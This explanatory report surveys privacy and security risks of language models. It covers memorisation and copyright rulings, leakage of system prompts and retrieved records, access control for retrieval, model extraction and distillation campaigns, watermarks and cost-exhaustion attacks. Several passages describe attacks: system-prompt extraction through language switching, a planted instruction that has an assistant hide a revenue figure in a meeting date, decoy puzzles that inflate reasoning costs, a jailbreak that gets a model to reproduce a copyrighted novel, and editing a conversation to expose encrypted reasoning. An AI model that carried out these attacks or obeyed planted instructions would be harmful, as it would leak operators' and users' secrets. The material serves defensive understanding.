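| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.74% |
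| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

With a budget of 2, an attacker who wants only one false alarm per 1,000 non-members can find at most about seven of every 1,000 members, so the protection is better than an accuracy of 88% suggests. These limits apply even to an attacker who knows every other record and has unlimited computing power, so real attacks usually do worse.

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with 1 billion parameters that the company trained with differential privacy from the start, using a privacy budget of at most 2. Each training step combined about 518,000 examples, so the added noise was small relative to what the examples had in common. The team tested about a million training samples and detected no memorisation, exact or approximate. All of the ordinary Gemma models in the comparison had memorised some text.

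The guarantee applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to a person. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. The combined privacy budget for seven copies could reach 14, which would allow a likelihood ratio of more than a million and provide hardly any formal protection.

The model also performs much worse than an ordinary one of the same size:

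| Test, score in % | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Private training doesn't account for the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design. Google says private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. The large loss in general knowledge is expected, since differential privacy is meant to stop a model from learning anything that appears in just one example.

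Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that privately trained models tend to make false claims rather than leave out facts they haven't learned. They trained a model further on some 20,000 Wikipedia articles, then had it write articles on topics from that set. For articles about AI, 32.9% of the model's claims were correct before this training, compared with 37.7% after ordinary training and 31.6% after private training with a privacy budget of 8. The private training appears to have cancelled the benefit of learning from the articles, even though a budget of 8 guarantees almost nothing against a determined attacker.

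### Privacy threat or copyright problem

For large models trained on web text, extraction is mainly a copyright problem. Extracted passages are mostly ones that many people have copied, and they usually don't contain private details. Knowing that someone's data was in a web crawl also reveals little about them, and attacks that try to detect this are often wrong.

The privacy threat is more serious for a model trained on a small set of sensitive records, such as a clinic's notes. Learning that someone's record is in such a dataset can reveal their diagnosis. Developers may also train on a small dataset several times over, which made membership inference noticeably easier in Hayes and colleagues' experiments. The argument for differential privacy is therefore strongest for these models, although Ramesh and colleagues' results suggest that it could make a medical model less accurate.

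An extracted book matters to copyright holders mainly as evidence in court, since readers are unlikely to pay $120 to extract a novel from a chatbot. In June 2025, two US judges ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training on books could be fair use, an exception to copyright. Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadow Library* (2026) explains that both rulings concerned the use of books as training inputs. According to Ahmed and colleagues, both judges noted that the authors who sued had not produced compelling evidence of infringing copies in the models' outputs.

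Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded books from pirate libraries. The court approved the agreement on 20 July 2026, but National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) points out that the settlement doesn't release claims about what the company's models output.

German courts have considered memorisation in cases brought by the music rights organisation GEMA. In one against OpenAI, a court found that both the extracted text and its memorised form inside the model can be infringing copies. That ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

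A Munich court ruled similarly against the music generator Suno, as The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* reports. GEMA had entered the lyrics, style and title of six well-known songs without specifying a melody, and Suno's models reproduced recognisable elements of the originals. The court also applied US law to the training done in the United States and rejected Suno's fair use defence. It distinguished the case from *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because Suno's users could extract the training material.

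No US appeals court has decided whether training generative models on copyrighted work is fair use. On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that ROSS Intelligence had no fair use defence for training a legal search engine on a competitor's case summaries. But Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* notes that the engine only returned passages from existing court opinions, and that the court distinguished it from systems that generate new text. OpenAI's request for a New York court to declare its training fair use was still pending in early November, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

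In the Suno case, the Munich court held Suno responsible rather than its users, partly because the prompts were simple and open-ended. If other courts follow this reasoning, liability may depend heavily on how someone extracts the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued *Harry Potter* after a plain request, similar to the prompts in the Suno case. GPT-4.1 did so only after a jailbreak that took 5,179 attempts, so OpenAI could more plausibly argue that the user was responsible.

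## Leaks of conversations, retrieved records and system prompts

A model can reveal a secret that was not in its training data. The application may copy the secret into the context window along with the user's question, and any part of that text can appear in the answer. If a developer writes a database password into the system prompt and adds "never reveal this", the password stays secret only as long as the model follows that instruction.

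Even when a model obeys an instruction not to reveal a secret, the secret can influence what it writes. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave each of seven models a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and had it write a short story. The word never appeared in the stories, but a second model asked to pick which of two stories was written with a given word was right up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When told to avoid anything associated with the word, most of the models steered so far from it that the second model did worse than chance, so reversing its guesses would still have revealed something. Short jokes leaked nothing, apparently because the models told the same few jokes whatever the word was.

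Recovering a password is much harder than picking between two stories, but *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless answers can carry enough traces of a secret number for an attacker to recover part or all of it. This works even on models that refuse every direct request, though the attacker has to know the number's length and prepare on the same model beforehand. The safest course is to keep the secret out of the context window.

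### Why OWASP renamed the risk

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* warned developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. The 2026 edition renamed the entry "hidden context exposure". Invicti explains that the old name suggested only that an attacker could learn the application's instructions. An attacker may also be able to extract any other text in the context window that users aren't meant to see, such as tool descriptions and retrieved company policies.

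The harm from a leaked system prompt depends on what the prompt contains. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* gives the example of a support chatbot whose system prompt says that customers with the code GOLD_42A get premium service. Anyone who extracts the prompt can claim to be one of those customers. In another example, the prompt contains a key to an outside service, which an attacker can use without going through the chatbot. A list of tool names is less useful to an attacker, but it helps them write more precise injections.

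Developers can avoid the first two problems by moving the secret and the decision into ordinary software. The application can check a customer's status in its own database. It can also store the key and use it to run tool calls, so the model only has to name the tool.

### System prompts that users obtain

Users have extracted the system prompts of many commercial products. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) points to public collections containing the prompts of Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products. It also cites a study of 14,904 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular purposes. The study found that 92.2% of them were vulnerable to system prompt extraction.

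Their own experiment covered 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. Each model's system prompt contained a random 16-character code and instructions never to reveal it, even in a poem or a translation. An AI agent, guided by a researcher, tried to get the code, and an attempt counted only if the exact code appeared in a reply. The agent got the code from 296 models, or 82%. Four models released later brought the total to 300 successes, of which 170 involved switching to a language other than English, most often French.

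The 82% is the share of models, not attempts, with at least one success. The catalogue also includes cheap models and ones built for role-play, so the figure is weak evidence about the best-defended products. Serpa and colleagues add that the code had no meaning, and a model might treat a real password differently. Still, a developer choosing a model from such a catalogue should expect users to be able to read the system prompt.

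### A question about salaries

Suppose a company indexes all its files, and an employee called Mina asks the staff assistant, "Am I paid fairly compared with my team?" The passages that best match her question come from the published pay bands and from a spreadsheet of everyone's salary, which human resources staff are allowed to open but Mina is not.

In one design, the search covers every file, and the system prompt instructs the model not to disclose individual salaries. The model might refuse to disclose a colleague's salary but tell Mina that the average on her team is £43,000. If the team has two people and Mina earns £40,000, she can work out that her colleague earns £46,000. The model might also disclose the salary if she claimed to work in human resources.

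In the other design, the application checks which files Mina may open and searches only those. Write D for all the company's files and Dᵤ for the ones that user u may open. For a question q, the model receives

top_k(q, Dᵤ),

the k passages from Mina's permitted files that best match her question. If someone changed every figure in the salary spreadsheet, Mina would get the same answers with the same probabilities, because nothing that produces them has read the spreadsheet. No wording of her question can change that.

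In the first design, the passages come from D, so the salaries can affect the answer, and only the model's behaviour limits how much. Access control determines which data a person can reach, whatever they ask for, so the filter counts as access control but the instruction doesn't.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to enforce permissions. The last row of the table adds the instruction to the model.

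| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate indexes | Restricted files have their own index, which other users' searches never touch | Duplicated files, and many combinations of groups to maintain |
| Filter during the search | Each passage carries its access rules, and the search skips forbidden ones | A change in permissions means updating every affected passage |
| Filter after the search | Software removes forbidden passages before the model reads them | If the filter fails, nothing else keeps the text from the model |
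| Instruction to the model | The system prompt tells the model to keep quiet | The model has already read the secret |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* considers filtering after the search not enough on its own for regulated data, but uses it as a backup to filtering during the search. Filtering after the search can also make the assistant less useful. If the five closest passages are all forbidden, the model receives nothing, even though the sixth might have answered the question.

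A language model could decide who may see what, but this would remove the guarantee that access rules are enforced. *ARBITER* (2025) describes such a system, which was 85% accurate. Its developers consider this not yet good enough for deployment. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of such defences, reports that a simple static filter did better.

A user who is allowed to open a document may still not be entitled to see everything in it. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues for a second check that removes details the user should not see, such as a colleague's pay in a report. This is useful, but the software has to recognise sensitive details, and it will miss some.

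### Wrong permissions and wrong recipients

A filter enforces whatever permissions the company has set, including careless ones. Slashdot relays a press report from November 2024 that some companies had chosen "allow all" for their human resources software. This caused little trouble until Microsoft's Copilot gave ordinary employees an easy way to find the exposed files, and some could then read an executive's inbox.

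Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* describes a finance analyst who asks about pay trends and gets figures from a bonus spreadsheet that she could always open but had never looked for. Petri fairly blames the permissions, but the assistant also increases the risk because the analyst no longer needs to know that the file exists. A company can check for this before launch by using an ordinary employee's account to ask the assistant about salaries, redundancies and disciplinary cases.

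Errors in the code can also defeat a correct policy. In January 2026, customers noticed that Copilot Chat was using emails labelled confidential, despite a policy meant to prevent this. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's explanation that a code fault let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that Microsoft has deployed a fix. Engineers can find and repair a faulty line in the code that enforces a fixed rule, but they can't repair a model's tendency to reveal information in the same way.

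An assistant that checks only the requester's permissions can leak data to other people who read its output. Suppose a human resources manager asks the assistant to draft a reply to Mina, who isn't allowed to see the salary spreadsheet. The manager's permissions let the spreadsheet into the context window, and the draft may quote it. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the assistant should use only documents that every recipient may read, unless the user explicitly consents.

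Their example shows why reviewing the draft is a weak substitute. A planted instruction makes the assistant encode a project's revenue of $7 million in an email to an outsider by suggesting a meeting on 7 May. The user sees an ordinary date and sends the email. The proposed rule would prevent this, but it would make the assistant considerably less useful for outside emails. Outsiders are allowed to read hardly any of a company's files, so the assistant would have to write without most of its sources or keep asking for consent. Bhatt and colleagues work for Microsoft, which already sells a product that applies the same principle to models trained on company documents.

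### Memory, software faults and shared links

An assistant with a memory can bring private information into a conversation where it doesn't belong. A user might mention an illness in March and in June ask for help with an email to her manager. If the application adds a stored note about the illness to the context window, it can influence the email. In an experiment, Fairoze and colleagues showed that a trained classifier could infer some facts in a user's stored memories, such as health conditions, from the assistant's routine replies. If several people share an account, one person's notes can also appear in the assistant's answers to another.

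Some leaks between users come from the software around the model, so refusal training can't prevent them. On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the fault to software that fetched user data over shared connections. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the queue, and the next request on that connection could receive it. OpenAI said the fault might also have exposed payment details, including the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window.

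Companies that serve several customers from one index have a related problem. According to SC Media, OWASP warns in its new list that an attacker may be able to infer things about another customer's documents even when the login controls work. This could happen, for instance, if the ranking of one customer's search results depends on word counts across all customers' files.

Users can publish conversations without realising how far they will spread. In the summer of 2025, thousands of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by link appeared in Google's search results. These users had ticked a box that made the chat discoverable, but many apparently did not understand what that meant, and OpenAI removed the option. Weeks later, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's Grok, whose share button created a public page without warning users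 that it would be searchable. Deleting such a page doesn't delete copies that other people have already made.

### Confidential material that people paste in

In 2023, Samsung engineers entered source code and notes from an internal meeting into ChatGPT, and the company then banned such tools on its devices. Politico reported in January 2026 that the acting head of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. The documents were not classified, but the uploads set off automatic security warnings.

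In both cases, the material went to OpenAI, not to a competitor or the public. The harm is that the organisation no longer controls who keeps the text or for how long. If the provider trains on the text, a later model might also memorise parts of it.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often employees paste secrets into chatbots. OWASP's voters and its incident records both rank sensitive information disclosure near the top, Infosecurity Magazine reports, but the records don't show how many employees do this. The Dutch data protection authority said in 2024 that it had received several reports of such breaches, including one in which a worker at a doctor's practice had entered patients' medical data into a chatbot. Such reports include only the cases that an employer noticed and disclosed.

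Better evidence comes from a public collection of chats whose users agreed to publication in return for free access. Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues reported in *Trust No Bot* (2024) that personal information appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. People who know that others will read their chats may be more careful than usual, so the rates in ordinary chats could be higher. Surveys by security vendors often give precise percentages for whole workforces, but they usually cover the vendor's own customers and depend on its definition of "sensitive". The vendors also have a financial interest in the results, because they sell products to prevent such leaks.

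### What happens to the text afterwards

The provider usually saves the conversation so that the user can return to it, and keeps logs to investigate abuse and faults. Its staff or contractors may read a sample. At the end of 2025, the main consumer services had these terms:

| Service | How long the company kept chats | Training |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deleted them, then normally up to 30 days | Unless the user opted out |
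| Claude | 30 days, or up to five years if the user allowed training | If the user allowed it |
| Gemini | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that human reviewers had read | Unless the user switched off saved activity |

These terms change often, so a company should check the current version before allowing staff to use a service. Business contracts usually exclude training by default, and some customers can arrange for the provider to keep no logs. An employee who uses a personal account at work gets none of these protections.

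A court can override a provider's promise to delete conversations. In May 2025, in the copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had chosen to delete. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended in September. The court later ordered it to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Removing names does little to hide the identity of someone who has described an unusual job or illness. A provider can fully protect conversations from courts, thieves and curious employees only by not keeping them.

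### What encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper can learn something about an encrypted chatbot conversation, because encryption hides the content of each packet of data but not its size or the time it was sent. Chatbots usually send an answer a few tokens at a time, so the packet sizes roughly follow the lengths of the words.

In November 2025, Microsoft researchers published Whisper Leak, an attack that infers the topic of an encrypted conversation with a model from packet sizes and timing. They asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 different ways, along with about 11,700 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart from the encrypted traffic. For many models, the classifiers did this almost perfectly. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network could collect such traffic.

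Picking out a rare topic is harder. The researchers estimated that with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering, an attacker could identify 5% to 20% of the target conversations on many models without any false alarms. But their sample was too small to establish this. Even if none of 11,700 unrelated questions had caused a false alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 3,900. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would cause two or three false alarms, and the attacker would probably miss the one target conversation among them. A match would then be poor evidence against any one person, though it could still help a government choose whom to investigate.

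OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer, so that the size of a piece no longer matches the length of its words. Mistral and xAI also introduced protections. In the researchers' tests, padding, sending several tokens together and adding fake packets all made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. A provider can also send the whole answer at once, but the total length and the delay still reveal a little, and the user waits longer for the first word.

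## Mass querying to copy a model or run up its costs

Model extraction, or copying a model from its answers, can take from three queries to many millions, depending on the model. Mass querying can also cost a company money directly, because every answer uses computing power.

### Three queries for a model with two inputs

Logistic regression is one of the simplest models in commercial use. Suppose a lender scores loan applicants on income (x₁) and missed payments (x₂), both converted to a standard scale, and returns the probability that it will approve the loan:

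p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

An attacker can reverse σ, since ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Each exact probability therefore gives them one linear equation, and three equations are enough to find the three unknown numbers:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | ln(p/(1 − p)) | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
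| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

A model with d inputs has d weights and a constant, so an attacker can recover it with d + 1 queries if none of the resulting equations follows from the others. A third query of (2, 0) would have been wasted, because the attacker could already work out that its result is 4.5.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Florian Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated attacks on two commercial services, BigML and Amazon. They also copied decision trees by using confidence scores and the option to leave some inputs blank. *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) reports that they needed an average of 41 queries to copy a two-class logistic regression perfectly. It adds that companies may adjust their models daily, so a perfect copy may soon differ from the original.

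Rounding the probabilities barely helps. With two decimal places, the lender would return 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, and the attacker would calculate 0.49, 1.95 and −0.98 instead of 0.5, 2 and −1.

If the lender returns only "approve" or "refuse", the attacker can search for the point where the decision changes. With x₁ fixed at 0, the lender switches to refusing at x₂ = 0.5. Ten queries, each halving the interval that contains this point, can narrow an interval of length 1 to about a thousandth. Two such points define the straight line between approvals and refusals, so about 20 queries are enough to copy the lender's decisions almost exactly, though not its probabilities. For more complicated models, Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks using only labels were less effective but still potentially harmful.

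### The last layer of a language model

Nobody can recover a whole commercial language model by solving equations like these, because it has billions of parameters in many layers, but its last step is linear. The model summarises the text so far as a list of h numbers, and the last layer multiplies this list by a table of weights to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The number h, the model's hidden width, is far smaller than the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

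In a toy model with a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, one prompt might give the scores (1, 0, 1, 2) and another (0, 1, 1, −1). The scores for any other prompt are then a weighted sum of these two lists. For example, (3, 2, 5, 4) is three times the first plus twice the second. An attacker who collects many lists and finds that two are enough to build all the rest knows that the width is 2. The attacker can also work out the last layer's weights from the lists, except for a change of coordinates that doesn't affect the outputs.

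In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used queries to recover the last layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. The interface returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but a setting called logit bias let customers raise the score of any token. The team raised each token's score until the token appeared in the list, then subtracted the amount they had added. They found that the models had hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000.

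One layer isn't much use to a competitor, although the width gives a clue to a model's size, which companies often keep secret. After the team reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make it harder.

The paper lists several ways to block the attack. A provider could remove logit bias, but developers use it to control what a model writes. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of that control. The provider could also append random numbers to the model's final list, so that the model looks wider than it is. Splitting the last layer in two would also work, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the new layer would have more than 10 billion weights.

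### Training on the answers

A model's behaviour is usually more useful to a competitor than its parameters. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The student has its own parameters and learns to make the teacher's answers more probable. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

A company that owns the teacher can train the student on the probability of every possible token at each step. An outsider typically sees only the chosen token, so they need more answers to teach the student as much. They also want the teacher's reasoning, because it shows the student how to solve similar problems, while the final answer alone teaches it very little.

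The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests in which Claude scored answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such scores to reward a model for better answers during training.

Anthropic argues that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. They certainly lose any filters that run on the provider's servers. The distilled model could learn the original's refusals, since these are text like any other answer, but its developer can delete them from the training data.

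### The allegations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work and that Chinese companies used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Just Security notes that Google also documented attempts to extract Gemini's abilities.

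Anthropic made much larger claims in September. The table combines its February figures with the later ones reported by EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) and two other accusations from The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*:

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Alleged in September |
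|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Ran a proxy service through a shell company |
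| SenseTime | Not named | Trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors |

The periods differ too much to rank the companies by total. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Anthropic told two senators in June that it had linked Alibaba to 28.8 million exchanges, from almost 25,000 accounts, between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's September figure for Alibaba is five times as high, for a period about twice as long. Alibaba may have sped up its querying, or Anthropic may have linked more traffic to it.

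Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. The company says the labs used proxy services, known as transfer stations, which open accounts with false identities and stolen cards or use keys stolen from real customers. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Some labs allegedly sent their own customers' questions to a competitor's model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Moonshot forwarded about 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. It spread the requests over 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. The users did not know their questions were going to Claude. The Free Press Journal reports that one of them, who Anthropic believes was probably linked to the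 Chinese military, asked Kimi about a person tracked by hundreds of security cameras in Chengdu.

### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the traffic it attributes to MiniMax moved to that model within 24 hours. The evidence is specific, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic holds the logs. Proxies that mix several customers' traffic also make it easier to attribute one lab's requests to another by mistake.

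None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed published its article. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, who called the accusation against Alibaba a "kick away the ladder" tactic. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign groups, mostly based in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander" and that the US government planned to help American companies coordinate against the distillation. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would worry Chinese labs.

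On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. The agencies also said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying the government ordered them. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes.

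The advisory is the closest thing to independent confirmation. It names five of the seven companies Anthropic accused, leaving out Xiaomi and SenseTime, and adds StepFun. But the agencies may have relied partly on data from the same American companies. Toner (2026), a researcher and former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that there is strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models.

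This evidence makes it very likely that Chinese labs have trained extensively on American models' outputs, though the exact counts are Anthropic's own. How much the practice helped is unknown, so the agencies' claim that it is the "core" of these companies' work remains unproven. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company couldn't measure them precisely. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers, but only the accused labs have everything needed to do that.

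American developers also learn from other companies' models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post claim that the US company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for its Inkling model. Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, so Thinking Machines would not have needed fake accounts to do this.

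### Hiding the reasoning

Returning fewer probabilities makes it harder to copy parameters but does little to prevent distillation, which needs only text. It also stops honest users from using the probabilities to judge a model's confidence.

Providers can withhold a model's reasoning and return only the answer. Anthropic's developer interface returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the customer's software sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue from them. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* reports that people got around the encryption by editing the conversation before a block to get Claude to print the reasoning inside it.

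For accounts opened since 31 August 2026, and for all accounts on its newest models, Anthropic now checks that the earlier conversation hasn't changed. If it has, the request fails unless the developer agrees to drop the affected reasoning. The check also affects developers with good reasons to edit a conversation, such as to shorten it or change an agent's tools. They may have to rewrite their software, and dropping the reasoning can greatly increase the number of tokens they pay for.

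Anthropic's early results are encouraging. EconoTimes reports that the company's safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. Anthropic measured this itself, and only on its own platform, so the figure doesn't show whether the labs moved to other American models. Anthropic also says its classifiers may block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. But if 0.1% of requests were blocked independently, an agent that makes 200 requests per task would be blocked at least once in about 18% of its tasks. Since 24 September, the company has again charged for some of the requests it blocks.

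### Spotting the pattern

A single request from a distiller can look harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations, all targeting the same narrow ability, arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

A detector that looks for repetitive traffic may flag an honest company that grades 50,000 customer calls with one prompt. Pattern detection also can't stop a lab that buys transcripts of real customers' conversations from a proxy. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers often exploited those programmes.

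A provider that suspects distillation can block the account or secretly make its answers worse. Secret changes don't alert the distiller to look for a workaround, but they leave a wrongly suspected customer with bad answers and no explanation. Anthropic tried a hidden safeguard of this kind on Claude Fable 5. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that in June the company apologised and began visibly switching flagged requests to an older model. Three months later, the US agencies recommended that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web objects that every false alarm would hurt an ordinary customer.

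### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to a model's text. In a common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves at each step, and the software slightly favours green tokens. Ordinary text of 200 tokens contains about 100 green ones, give or take seven. Fewer than one in 50,000 such texts would contain 130 or more by chance.

A student trained on such text can inherit a weak preference for green tokens. If it picks them 51% of the time, a tester needs about 40,000 tokens of its output to get similarly strong evidence. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Tom Sander and colleagues detected this trace with high confidence even when only 5% of the student's training text was watermarked.

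Account checks can't detect the sale of transcripts, but a watermark can survive it. The watermark doesn't prevent copying, however, and a distiller can weaken it by rewording the answers or mixing in text from other teacher models. It also doesn't prove fraud, because a developer might have collected watermarked text from public web pages. Watermarking slightly distorts word choice for honest users. Providers can keep this distortion small in essays, but code is hard to watermark because it often has only one correct next token.

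### Running up the bill

Resource exhaustion means making a model do so much work that it becomes slow or expensive. A language model does more calculation for every extra token it reads or writes, whereas an ordinary image classifier does the same amount for every picture of a given size. In *Sponge Examples* (2021), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues searched for inputs that waste computation, such as odd strings of characters that split into many tokens. These inputs raised the response time of Microsoft's translation service from about a millisecond to six seconds.

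Models that reason before answering give attackers another way to waste computation, because a short prompt can lead to thousands of tokens of reasoning. If each request produces 30,000 output tokens at $20 per million, one request costs $0.60 and 10,000 cost $6,000. A single request can cost much more. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list Claude Fable 5.2 at $40 per million output tokens, with up to 128,000 tokens per answer, so the longest answer costs about $5.12. Input costs $8 per million tokens, so a request that nearly fills the model's million-token window costs almost $8 before the model writes anything.

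An attacker who buys access directly has to pay for their own queries, so running up costs makes more sense against an operator that offers a free or flat-rate chatbot and pays for its model by the token.

A third party can also run up a model's costs by planting text that the model will read. In *OverThink* (2025), Abhinav Kumar and colleagues hid decoy puzzles in web content. The model solved the puzzle in its reasoning and then answered the user's real question, so the answer gave no sign of the attack. The slowdown was up to 18-fold on one set of questions and 46-fold on another. Because the puzzles are harmless, a filter for harmful content would not catch them.

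Agents can waste even more if they get stuck in a loop. A tool may keep returning an error that the agent keeps trying to fix, or a planted page may keep directing it to another page. The agent usually resends the whole conversation to the model at each step. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, 200 steps use 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 40.2 million input tokens, which cost about $322 at $8 per million. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the cost. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which reduces the bill.

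Many of the clearest real incidents involve stolen keys rather than clever prompts. In January 2025, Microsoft announced a lawsuit against a group it accused of using customers' stolen keys to generate harmful images. Anthropic describes a 2026 case in which suspected members of ShinyHunters used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Requests made with a stolen key normally go on the victim's account and may look like the victim's own work. Tests have shown that decoy puzzles work, but they provide little evidence of how often criminals use them.

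### Spending caps

An operator can limit the loss at several levels:

| Cap | What it prevents | What it costs honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per request, including reasoning | One prompt that produces a huge answer | The model may stop before it finishes a hard problem |
| Steps or total tokens per agent task | Endless loops | Long jobs may end half done |
| Spending per user per day | One account using up the budget | Heavy users have to wait |
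| Total spending per month | An unlimited bill | The service stops for everyone |

With a cap of 4,000 output tokens per request, the 10,000 requests in the first example would cost at most $800 instead of $6,000. For an agent, the operator also needs a limit on the whole task, because every step in a loop can stay below the per-request cap. Software can also stop an agent that repeats a tool call with the same details.

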